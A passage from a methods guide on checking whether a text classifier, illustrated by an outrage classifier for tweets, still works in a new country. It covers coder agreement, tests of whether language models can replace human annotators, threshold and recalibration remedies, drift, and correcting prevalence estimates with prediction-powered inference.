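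However, the Bulgarian classifier agreed with its coders slightly more than they agreed with each other, and so did one for tweets about the stock market, where the coders' alpha was 0.44. This is possible because each coder makes mistakes that the others don't. Suppose the two categories are equally common and two coders each label 90 percent of texts correctly, with independent errors. They agree with each other on 82 percent of texts, a kappa of 0.64. A perfect classifier would agree with either of them on 90 percent, a kappa of 0.80. In this simple case the limit is the square root of the coders' kappa. A classifier can score even higher if it shares the coders' errors or is compared with a majority label, which contains fewer individual mistakes.

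Coder agreement is therefore best treated as the score to expect from one more coder of the same quality. A kappa of 0.34 between classifier and coders would be very poor if the coders' kappa with one another were 0.80. If the coders' own kappa were only 0.35, the classifier would agree with them about as well as another person would, and the researcher should look at the codebook before blaming the classifier.

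Mozetič and colleagues also found a large loss that coder disagreement can't explain. Their general English classifier, trained on 90,000 tweets, had an alpha of 0.24 on environmental tweets. A classifier trained on only about 20,000 environmental tweets reached 0.40. But the general classifier had the higher accuracy, 60 percent against 56, so anyone comparing accuracy alone would have wrongly chosen it.

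Having coders label some texts twice helps identify unreliable coders. In a study by Mozetič and colleagues, one coder labelled over 95 percent of the Spanish tweets and had an alpha of only 0.24 with their own earlier labels. The classifier trained on those tweets got worse as the researchers added more of them. They suggest, as a rule of thumb for such data, that coders should reach an alpha of 0.6 with themselves and 0.4 with one another. The 0.4 minimum is far below Krippendorff's, so experienced researchers don't share one standard.

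### The Digital Outrage Classifier

The outrage classifier in the running example is invented, but Brady and colleagues built a real one, the Digital Outrage Classifier, to study how likes and shares affect outrage on American Twitter. They counted a tweet as moral outrage if the writer was responding to a perceived violation of their personal morals, felt emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt, and reacted, for example, by blaming someone or wanting to punish them. The training data came from five controversies in the United States.

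| Controversy | Tweets | Share with outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court | 16,000 | 52% |
| Students from Covington filmed with a Native American man | 2,500 | 26% |
| Passenger dragged off a United Airlines flight | 2,500 | 20% |
| Actor Jussie Smollett accused of staging a hate crime | 2,500 | 23% |
| Ban on transgender people in the military | 2,500 | 53% |

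Ten trained crowd workers, five liberals and five conservatives, labelled each Kavanaugh tweet. The average of their ten labels had a reliability of 0.82. Expert coders labelled the other 10,000 tweets. In cross-validation on all 26,000, the classifier had an accuracy of 75 percent and an F1 of 0.71. Labelling every tweet "no outrage" would have been right 56 percent of the time. If the F1 refers to the outrage category, these figures imply a precision of about 0.72, a recall of 0.70 and a kappa of 0.49.

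Brady and colleagues also checked that the classifier measured more than general negativity. Its labels agreed with those of a negative sentiment classifier in only 29 percent of cases.

The developers then tested whether the classifier could stand in for an expert. Eight experts labelled 500 tweets, and the reliability of their average, ICC(2,8), was 0.88. When the classifier replaced one of the eight, the reliability was 0.87, averaged over all possible replacements. The two values were statistically indistinguishable, and the developers concluded that the classifier's outrage labels were consistent with those of experts.

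Averaging over eight raters makes this test much easier to pass than it sounds. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, R, from the reliability of a single rater, r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A single expert was only moderately reliable (r of about 0.48), and averaging across eight experts (k = 8) raised the reliability to R = 0.88. For a single crowd worker, r is about 0.31.

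*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that replacing one rater matters less as a panel grows. If the eight experts on this panel are about equally good, replacing one with a program that labels tweets at random would lower the panel's reliability only from 0.88 to about 0.82. Replacing one with the classifier lowered it to 0.87, which implies a correlation of about 0.39 between the classifier and a single expert, compared with about 0.48 between two experts. Because the published reliabilities are rounded, the classifier's correlation could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.47. The classifier was clearly better than random labelling, but the test can't show that it was as good as an expert.

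The result also applies only to tweets like those 500. Brady and colleagues trained the classifier (DOC) on consensus labels and point out that particular networks may express outrage in their own ways. They call it "essential that researchers perform validity tests when applying DOC to a new sample". Even if DOC kept its implied recall and false positive rate in a country where 10 percent of tweets express outrage, its precision would fall from 0.72 to about 0.27.

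### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a more demanding way to decide whether a program can replace a coder. The test was designed for language models, but it requires only labels, so it works for any classifier.

1. At least three coders and the classifier label the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
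2. The researcher sets one coder aside. For each text, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining coders who agree with the classifier, and the share who agree with the coder set aside.
3. The researcher counts how often the classifier does at least as well as that coder (ρ_f) and how often the coder does at least as well as the classifier (ρ_h). Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test shows whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the savings from using a program. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the coders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
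5. The researcher repeats this for every coder and adjusts the results for multiple testing, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries.
6. The classifier passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

Suppose the classifier and one coder tie on 80 of 100 tweets, the coder does better on 12 and the classifier on 8. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92. With an ε of 0.15, t = (0.04 − 0.15)/0.045 = −2.5 and p is about 0.008, so the classifier wins. With an ε of 0.1, p is about 0.09 and it doesn't. A classifier can therefore pass while being slightly worse than every coder, and the verdict depends heavily on ε. In the authors' data, nearly all models failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3.

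The test is also too lenient when the category is rare. Suppose a coder labels 10 of 100 tweets as outrage, and the other coders support nine of those labels and reject one. A program that never flags anything ties with that coder on the other 90 tweets, loses on nine and wins on one. Its disadvantage is 0.08, so with an ε of 0.2 it easily beats that coder (t = −3.9), and if the other coders are similar it passes the whole test. Something like this happened when Calderon and colleagues tested models on rating the consistency of summaries. The coders gave the top score 89 percent of the time, and only the model that gave it about as often passed. They propose weighting the texts to make up for unequal categories. The outrage researcher would need to do that or also require a minimum recall.

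Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models and ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. Within the skin-lesion image dataset, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For use in several domains, the authors recommend testing each domain separately and correcting for the total number of tests. A model that passed on American tweets would therefore need a separate test on tweets from another country.

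The original test requires the same coders to label all the texts, which is impractical with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues' version removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per text, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether alpha falls by more than a small margin, by default a tenth of the coders' disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 percent of cases with a standard prompt and in 47 percent with the best prompt for each case. On one image dataset that also had independent correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

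Passing the test means little if the coders hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that labelled at random started to pass once the coders' alpha fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

### When people and models disagree about the same texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions whether human labels should take precedence at all. For each of the 14 political science studies, its three authors, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts using the same codebook as 13 language models, without discussing difficult cases. In addition, 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

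| | Seven studies with higher coder agreement | Seven studies with lower coder agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha of models with coders, excluding the weakest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with the third coder when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with the third coder when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

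The models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same texts. Crowd workers also disagreed more about those texts, but they agreed less with the coders than the models did. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders' agreement with most of the recent models also rose, although two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

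The authors conclude that when a model disagrees with a coder, the cause is often ambiguity in the texts or the rules rather than a mistake by the model. The evidence that models and coders share difficulties is convincing. The evidence that models equal careful human coding is weaker, because the coders had no training, pilot round or discussion. The authors acknowledge that a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. They also based most of the codebooks on short descriptions in published articles, though a check with three original codebooks gave similar results.

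The study's argument applies best to a new population when the coders know the setting well, because a model and coders from abroad may miss the same things.

### Majority vote, adjudication and keeping the disagreement

Calculating precision and recall usually requires one label per tweet. With three coders and two categories, a majority vote always provides one. This works well against carelessness, because two coders seldom make the same slip on the same tweet, but not when coders disagree because they know different things. If only one of the three recognises a regional insult, the other two will outvote that coder. Calderon and colleagues make the same point about hate speech, where often only one coder, frequently from an underrepresented group, notices that a text is offensive.

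Omar and colleagues simulated coders from a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If the coders' backgrounds are recorded and at least three coders from a group labelled each text, the researcher can run the test within that group.

In adjudication, an experienced coder decides the disputed cases. Mozetič and colleagues recommend sending extreme disagreements, such as negative against positive, to a "master" annotator, who settles the label and writes a short guideline for similar cases. This improves the codebook, but it takes longer than voting and leaves all the hardest tweets to one person's judgment. The adjudicator should work without seeing the classifier's output, as the other coders do. The researcher should calculate alpha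 from the coders' original, independent labels, since adjudication removes the disagreements that alpha measures.

Whichever method researchers use, keeping the individual labels lets them measure the classifier's performance separately on clear and disputed cases. Suppose the three coders were unanimous about 60 of the 100 outrage tweets in the target sample and split two to one on the other 40. If the classifier flagged 40 of the unanimous tweets and 10 of the disputed ones, its recall would be 0.67 on clear outrage and 0.25 on disputed outrage. The overall recall of 0.50 would depend partly on how many borderline tweets count as outrage under the codebook.

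The researcher can also show how much the ambiguity affects the results. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes calculating a result twice, first with all ambiguous texts counted as outside the category and then with all of them counted as inside it. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 target tweets are ambiguous under the codebook, and the majority labelled 30 of them as outrage. That leaves 70 clear cases of outrage, so prevalence in the sample lies between 7 and 13 percent. This range is slightly wider than the sampling interval of 8 to 12 percent, and coding more tweets would not narrow it. The method assumes that the clear texts are labelled correctly. It also requires someone to judge which texts are ambiguous. The paper advises including any text for which another label would be defensible, because missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

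## Deciding whether the classifier is good enough, and adapting it if not

The outrage classifier has a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.50 on the target tweets. Whether that is good enough depends on which errors would damage the study, so there is no general cut-off.

### What each use requires

| Use | Error that matters most | Result on the 1,000 target tweets | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
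| Finding texts to read | Missed texts | 50 of 100 outrage tweets found | For examples, but not for a complete collection |
| Removing posts | False positives | 90 of 140 removals would be mistakes | No |
| Estimating prevalence | A surplus of one error over the other | 140 flags for 100 outrage tweets | Not without correction |
| Comparing groups | Error rates that differ between groups | The overall figures don't show this | Unknown |

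Someone who reads every flagged tweet can discard the false positives, so they only take extra time to read. About one in three flagged tweets expresses outrage, compared with one in ten tweets chosen at random, so a person collecting examples has to read far fewer tweets. The missed tweets are the bigger problem, because the reader never sees them. If most of them are sarcastic, the collection will misrepresent how people in this country express outrage.

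Automatic removal has no such reader. Run on 100,000 target tweets, the classifier would delete 9,000 harmless ones to remove 5,000 that express outrage.

When estimating prevalence, misses and false positives offset each other. The classifier's count is 5 percent too low for the source tweets (380 against 400) and 40 percent too high for the target tweets. F1 doesn't measure this error in the count. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, compared several thresholds for a classifier that labels sentences from news articles and party manifestos with 19 values, such as security and achievement. Two ways of setting the threshold had almost the same macro-averaged F1 (0.335 and 0.336). With one, the classifier found 28 percent too many mentions of values, while with the other its count was within 1 percent of the experts' total.

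Comparisons are the hardest use to judge. Suppose half of the target tweets come from opposition supporters and half from government supporters, and the classifier flags 16 percent of the opposition tweets and 12 percent of the government ones. If recall is 0.50 and the false positive rate is 0.10 in both groups, outrage is three times as common among opposition supporters (15 against 5 percent). But if recall is 0.70 for opposition supporters and 0.30 for government supporters, with the same false positive rate, outrage is equally common in both groups, at 10 percent. Both cases give the four cell counts of the running example when the groups are pooled, so the researcher has to measure the error rates separately in each group.

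It is best to write down the required figures before looking at the results. For example, a platform that accepts at most one mistaken removal in twenty might require the lower end of the confidence interval for precision to be at least 0.95.

### Diagnosing a failure

The coded sample contains 50 missed outrage tweets and 90 false positives, few enough for the researcher to read them all along with their scores. The four usual causes of such errors produce different patterns in the tweets and scores.

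Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a wrong threshold moves the two in the same direction. If recall had fallen from 0.80 to 0.50 and the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.02, the threshold would be the first thing to check. In the running example, the false positive rate is 0.10 in both countries and only recall has fallen, so no threshold can restore the classifier's source performance.

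Unfamiliar vocabulary makes the classifier miss texts that coders found easy to label, and give them low scores. The researcher can replace the local word with an American equivalent and run the classifier again. If the score rises sharply, the local word caused the miss.

When the concept differs, the words are familiar but coders in the two countries would label the same text differently. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate this problem from a change of language. They trained a classifier on one collection of English tweets and tested it on English, French and Arabic texts from a second collection. The loss on the English texts can't be due to language, so they attributed it to differences between the collections, including their coding rules. They attributed any further loss on French or Arabic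 to language. The first loss was much larger. In the second collection, the researchers counted every text as offensive unless its coders had marked it simply as normal, so even a text marked only "fearful" counted. By that rule, 88 percent of its English texts were offensive, compared with about a third of the training tweets, so some of the loss may come from this difference in prevalence. If the target coders have already labelled some American tweets to link the two teams, those labels can serve as a similar test, because poor agreement with the classifier on those tweets would point to a difference in concept.

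The human labels are probably poor if the errors cluster around one coder or one day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites evidence that judgments of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. Coders who lack background knowledge also add noise. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, suggests training expert coders when a task needs more context than crowd workers can absorb quickly. To check the labels, a new coder can relabel some of the tweets without seeing the earlier labels. These should include tweets on which coders and classifier agreed, because if the new coder sees only the disputed ones, every correction will favour the classifier.

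Suppose that, in the running example, 30 of the 50 missed tweets are sarcastic and 12 use local words of blame. All 42 score below 0.3, and the other eight score between 0.3 and 0.5. Many of the false positives use familiar words in another sense, such as "wicked" as praise. The classifier then has a vocabulary problem and a concept problem, but only a slight threshold problem.

### Moving the threshold and recalibrating the scores

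The remedies differ in cost and in what they can repair. The last column leaves out the labels needed to test the result.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many or too few flags | A few hundred, more if the category is rare |
| Recalibrate the scores | Scores that are not true probabilities | A few hundred, more if the category is rare |
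| Continue pretraining | Unfamiliar vocabulary | None |
| Fine-tune on target labels | Vocabulary and differences in concept | Under 100 to about 2,000 |
| Train a new classifier | A source classifier not worth keeping | About 300 to several thousand |
| Narrow the claim | Nothing, but it excludes cases the classifier can't handle | None |

Moving the threshold takes minutes once the sample exists. With the scores supposed above, the researcher could choose among these:

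| Threshold | Tweets flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 208 | 58 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 140 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

A reader who wants to find as much outrage as possible would choose 0.30, and one who wants a few clear examples would choose 0.90. At 0.65, the 57 misses and 57 false positives cancel out, so the classifier flags as many tweets as the coders did. This is the prevalence-matched threshold, which came within 1 percent in Yeste and Rosso's study. When they set such thresholds using only 50 coded documents, or roughly 1,400 sentences, the total was still typically within 4.4 percent.

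The method works only if the new texts resemble the coded ones. Applying the same thresholds to each of the nine languages in the corpus gave totals for each language that were off by 16.5 percent on average, and it understated differences between languages by about 40 percent. The gain is modest for the coded population itself, since the coders' labels already give an estimate of prevalence.

Before attributing an improvement to any other repair, the researcher should choose a suitable threshold for each classifier, old and new. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a study of medical records, a new method seemed to raise F1 by 0.089 on diabetes data in which prevalence had risen from 21 to 50 percent. The improvement disappeared once every model, including the old one, had a threshold chosen by cross-validation.

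Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies. In the example, only 7 of the 40 tweets scored between 0.50 and 0.65 express outrage, so their recalibrated scores would be about 0.18. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a two-parameter logistic curve to the coded tweets. It keeps the tweets in the same order, so a sarcastic tweet near the bottom of the ranking stays there.

Correction methods that need no labels seem to achieve much less than recalibration on labelled texts. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested both on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each category its user defines. They resampled a dataset to change the prevalence of hate speech and measured the average gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 with a label-free correction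 and 0.071 with recalibration on labelled texts. The labels could come from the original population because the simulation changed only prevalence, but for a new country they would have to come from that country.

### Continuing pretraining on unlabelled text

If the classifier uses a language model, the researcher can train that model further on unlabelled target tweets by having it predict hidden words. The researcher then has to fine-tune it again on the labelled American tweets, so this works only if the developers have released them. The extra training can teach the model which local words resemble known words of blame, and perhaps that "wicked" often appears beside compliments. It can't teach the model that local people regard a cold, formal rebuke as outrage, because only labels contain that information.

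On random Nigerian tweets, extra pretraining of this kind added about 11 points of average precision, but a model already trained on English tweets did just as well without it. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets, cites evidence that language models built for African languages consistently outperform massively multilingual ones. So it is worth looking for an existing model that suits the target before training one.

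### Fine-tuning on target labels

Fine-tuning continues the classifier's training on labelled target texts. The labels can come from people, another model or the classifier itself. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, compared these sources by training a BERT classifier on one of three English hate speech datasets and adapting it to another, for all six source-target pairs. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

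| Target labels used for fine-tuning | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.672 |
| The classifier's own confident labels | 0.647 |
| 200 human labels | 0.765 |
| 2,000 human labels | 0.891 |
| Confident labels from the language model Llama 3 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3 labels and 200 human labels | 0.865 |
| Llama 3 labels and 2,000 human labels | 0.899 |

Training the classifier on its own labels made it slightly worse, presumably because this reinforced its existing mistakes. Labels from Llama 3 helped more than several hundred human labels, but they reflected what Llama 3 treats as hate speech. On one dataset, 35 percent of Llama 3's high-confidence labels were wrong, and nearly all of those errors were false positives. The datasets are also older than Llama 3, so it may have been trained on them. On a separate test set for one of the targets, the classifier scored well below Llama 3 itself (0.66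 and 0.68 against 0.76), even after training on 2,000 human labels combined with Llama 3's.

Even a very small number of labels may help. In *Learning the Topic, Not the Language*, Nasuto, Iacus and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model to label tweets as unrelated to immigration, neutral, in favour of it or against it. They trained one version on 1,875 English and Spanish tweets, and for another they added 75 tweets in each of ten other languages. They tested both versions on these twelve languages and on Korean, which was in neither version's fine-tuning data.

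| Language | Test tweets | F1, English and Spanish only | F1, twelve languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 425 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 225 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 125 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Portuguese | 125 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| French | 125 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Korean | 70 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| German | 25 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

F1 rose in nine of the ten added languages and fell in German. Five of the ten had only 25 test tweets, so their individual results are weak evidence, but the Turkish gain was measured on a reasonable sample.

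Nasuto and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to recognise a topic from examples in one or two languages, but recognises a stance better when trained on more languages. The English and Spanish version was best at identifying tweets unrelated to immigration, and the twelve-language version was best at identifying support for it. Their conclusion seems plausible, but the analysis included tweets used for training. The twelve-language version was trained on the correct labels for many of the tweets in the added languages, which probably exaggerates its advantage. The Korean score is high partly because a large share of the Korean tweets are unrelated to immigration, and these are easy to classify. The researchers found all the tweets by keyword, so the results don't show how well the model recognises immigration tweets without those words.

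Outrage is closer to stance than to topic, so the outrage researcher will probably need some local labels. These don't have to be a random sample, because they are for training, not estimation. Choosing tweets with high classifier scores or local words of blame will yield more examples of outrage per hour of coding.

Fine-tuning on target texts alone can make the classifier worse on source texts. Ren and colleagues found that it reduced performance there four to nine times as much as training on source and target texts together. A researcher who wants to compare the two countries with one classifier should therefore include American tweets in the training data and test the classifier on tweets from both countries.

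### Training a new classifier

*Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models* (Wang 2023, *Political Analysis*) replied to the study that applied a manifesto classifier to New Zealand speeches. In that study, Osnabrügge and colleagues had paid for 4,165 labelled speeches just to check their classifier. Wang argued that these labels were enough to train a better one, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 2,915 of the speeches. Wang used another 625 to decide when to stop training and the remaining 625 to test the model. The table gives accuracy on the same test speeches, averaged over five runs.

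| | Manifesto classifier | RoBERTa trained on speeches |
|---|---|---|
| 44 topics | 41.4% | 52.7% |
| 8 topics | 51.5% | 63.1% |

RoBERTa did better than the manifesto classifier even with only 300 training speeches. But Wang used about 1,900 other labelled speeches to pick the best version from each training run, which a researcher with only 300 labels couldn't do. The manifesto classifier also used an older method, logistic regression, so without a RoBERTa model trained on the manifestos, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from local labels and how much from the newer method. RoBERTa's advantage disappeared on rare topics, which had only a handful of training examples.

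Anyone who has coded a few thousand target texts for validation should at least try training on them. With 1,000 tweets the choice is harder, because training on 600 would leave only 400 for testing. About 40 of those would be outrage tweets, so the confidence interval for a recall of 0.50 would run from 0.35 to 0.65. Cross-validation makes better use of a small sample.

The number of labels a new classifier needs depends heavily on the task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) tested simple classifiers, trained without a language model, on news topics in 16 languages and tweet sentiment in 12, nearly all of them African. With 400 labels, the news classifiers reached 90 percent of the F1 they achieved with all the data, while the sentiment classifiers reached 78 percent. In 11 of the 12 sentiment languages, the classifiers were still improving when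 all the labels had been used, in some cases thousands. Adding labelled texts from the other languages helped considerably when there were only 25 local labels, but no longer helped at 800. With all the local data, adding them made most of the classifiers worse.

Iqbal and colleagues tested how many labels a fine-tuned classifier needs to overtake Jev, which needs no training labels. The classifier needed between 100 and 250 labels to sort hate speech data into three categories, but 2,500 to 5,000 to sort requests to a home assistant into 64 categories. Nearly a third of the texts in the hate speech dataset were hateful. If only 10 percent of tweets express outrage, a random sample of 250 would contain only about 25 that do, so the researcher would need more labels or a sample selected to include more outrage.

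### Narrowing the claim

Sometimes the easiest honest solution is to claim less. If all 50 outrage tweets the classifier found were literal, it found 50 of the 70 literal ones, a recall of 0.71. The researcher could report only on literal outrage and say that sarcasm is excluded. This doesn't remove the false positives, so precision stays at 0.36. It also limits comparisons, because a country where people are more sarcastic would seem less outraged than it is. Other studies might exclude a language, topic or platform where the classifier fails.

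### Testing the repaired classifier

A repaired classifier needs fresh test labels, as does a newly chosen threshold. A classifier fine-tuned on the 1,000 coded tweets may have memorised them, and a narrower definition chosen after reading the errors will fit those errors better than new ones. The resulting overestimate of performance can be small. Shubeli and colleagues point out that their best result, an AUC of 0.914, is optimistic because they used the test texts to pick the best method for each pair of datasets. The best single rule for choosing texts scored 0.906. But they were choosing among a few similar methods with thousands of test texts, and chance can inflate the result much more for a researcher with 100 outrage tweets.

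The new test tweets have to be a random sample, even if the training tweets were not. If the researcher set some tweets aside before reading the errors, they can use those.

### When a validation expires

A validation on a random sample of tweets from 2025 remains valid for that year's tweets, but not for later ones if tweets have changed since then.

New events are the most obvious reason. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that sentiment classifiers' accuracy dropped by up to 23.4 percent on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6 percent on posts about an election. An outrage classifier validated in a quiet year could fail in the same way when a scandal brings new names, slogans and jokes.

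Vocabulary also changes without any single event. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most scored worse on detecting hateful posts over that period. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Much of that decline probably reflects a drop in the share of posts that were hateful. The scores of several models that flagged almost nothing imply that this share fell from about half of the 2017 sample to 30 percent of the 2022 one. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64, even if its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same.

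Di Bonaventura and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence that new words cause errors. They took 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaced one expression with a recent coinage. The meaning stayed the same, so the label should have too. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9 percent.

Changes to a platform can matter as much as changes in language. A new length limit, moderation policy or ranking system affects who posts and how they write. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) followed a classifier trained once to predict which questions would engage users on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing, within 52 weeks. A classifier retrained every quarter stayed much more stable. What engages users probably changes faster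 than what outrage means, so this result doesn't imply that every classifier fails within a year.

Between validations, the researcher can watch for warning signs that need no coding, such as a sudden change in the share of flagged tweets or a rise in words absent from the training data. Neither would reveal that a familiar word had changed its meaning, so the researcher still needs to hand-code a small sample occasionally. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends starting with a couple of hundred labelled texts for a yes-or-no category and prioritizing label quality over quantity. In a random sample of 200 tweets, about 20 would express outrage, and the confidence interval for a recall of 0.50 would be 0.30 to 0.70. That is enough to detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.50, but not one from 0.80 to 0.70.

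## Correcting counts and group comparisons with the hand-coded sample

The outrage researcher may only need to know how common outrage is in the target country, or whether opposition supporters express more of it than government supporters do. If the researcher simply counts the classifier's flags, its errors carry over into the answer, a problem known as misclassification bias. In the running example, the classifier flags 14 percent of the target tweets, while the coders found outrage in 10 percent. The researcher can use the coders' sample to correct estimates that cover all the tweets, including those nobody has coded.

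### Why an accurate classifier can miscount

A classifier's count is right only if its misses and false positives are equally numerous. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f, this requires

π(1 − r) = (1 − π)f

With the source error rates, a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, misses and false positives are equal when one tweet in three expresses outrage. The classifier overcounts outrage when it is rarer than that and undercounts it when it is more common. Even if the classifier worked as well in the target country as on American tweets, it would flag 17 percent of tweets there, when only 10 percent express outrage. The fall in recall lowers the count to 14 percent. This is closer to the truth because the extra misses offset some of the false positives, so an accurate total is not evidence that a classifier works well.

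Running the classifier on more tweets doesn't correct its mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 coded tweets are a random sample from a corpus of 100,000, and the classifier flags 14.5 percent of the corpus as outrage. The 95 percent interval for that share runs from 14.3 to 14.7 percent, while the interval from the hand-coded sample runs from 8 to 12 percent. The narrower interval accounts for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulates the same problem in a regression. With labels that were 90 percent accurate, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

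### The adjusted count

The oldest correction works backwards from the classifier's error rates. The share of tweets that the classifier flags, q, consists of the outrage it finds and the false positives:

q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for the prevalence gives the adjusted count, which Yeste and Rosso credit to the computer scientist George Forman:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

With the source error rates, the estimate for the target tweets is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5.7 percent. With the target rates, it is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 10 percent. The raw count of 14 percent is four points too high, and the estimate from the source rates is more than four points too low. A researcher who takes recall and the false positive rate from the developers' published tests is using source rates, so the corrected estimate may be no more accurate than the raw count.

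The 10 percent estimate only reproduces what the coders already found in the same tweets. The formula is useful for the other tweets in the corpus, but its estimates there are imprecise. With 14.5 percent flagged, the adjusted estimate is 0.045/0.40, or 11.3 percent. But the false positive rate comes from a sample, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.08 to 0.12. A rate of 0.08 would give an estimate of 15.5 percent, and a rate of 0.12 would give 6.6 percent. If the classifier flagged only 9 percent of another corpus, the formula would return a negative prevalence.

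The correction divides by r − f, which is only 0.40 here, so it magnifies errors in the rates. The closer a classifier's recall is to its false positive rate, the more it magnifies them.

### Prediction-powered inference

A safer method subtracts the classifier's average error instead of dividing by anything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's count for the whole corpus and correct it by the amount that the classifier overcounted in the coded sample:

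estimate = (share flagged in the corpus) − (share flagged in the sample − share coded as outrage in the sample)

For the outrage corpus this is 0.145 − (0.14 − 0.10) = 0.105. The standard error is

√(variance of (flag − coder's label)/n + variance of flags/N)

where n is the number of coded tweets and N is the number in the corpus. A flag minus a coder's label is 1 for each of the 90 false positives, −1 for each of the 50 misses and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.138. With n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the standard error is 0.012.

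The researcher doesn't have to assume anything about the classifier's quality, but the coded texts must come from the same population as the corpus. If the researcher used the American sample instead, where the classifier flagged 380 tweets and the coders found 400, the correction would add two points and give 16.5 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected count.

The classifier must also be independent of the coded sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate stays valid when predictions are poor but can become invalid when they depend on the coded data. A classifier fine-tuned on the 1,000 coded tweets might label nearly all of them correctly and so seem to need almost no correction, even though it still made errors on the rest of the corpus. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the coded tweets into parts, as in cross-validation,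 and measuring the errors on each part with a version of the classifier trained on the other parts.

### How much a weak classifier adds

The basic estimate is valid, but the researcher would have gotten a more precise one by ignoring the classifier. Hand coding alone gives 10 percent with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000), or 0.0095, compared with 0.012 for the basic estimate.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed a remedy. They multiply the classifier's contribution by a weight, λ:

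estimate = share coded as outrage + λ × (share flagged in the corpus − share flagged in the sample)

With λ = 0, this estimate uses only the hand coding, and with λ = 1 it is the basic estimate. The classifier flagged 14.5 percent of the corpus but only 14 percent of the sample, so the sample may by chance contain slightly less outrage than the corpus. The basic estimate adds the full half-point difference to the hand-coded rate. But 36 percent of flagged tweets express outrage, compared with 6 percent of unflagged ones, so each extra flagged tweet raises the expected number of outrage tweets by only about 0.3. The best weight is therefore about 0.3, and the estimate is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.005, or 10.15 percent.

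| Estimate for the corpus | Prevalence | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's count | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.143 to 0.147 |
| Adjusted count, target error rates | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Hand coding alone | 0.100 | 0.0095 | 0.081 to 0.119 |
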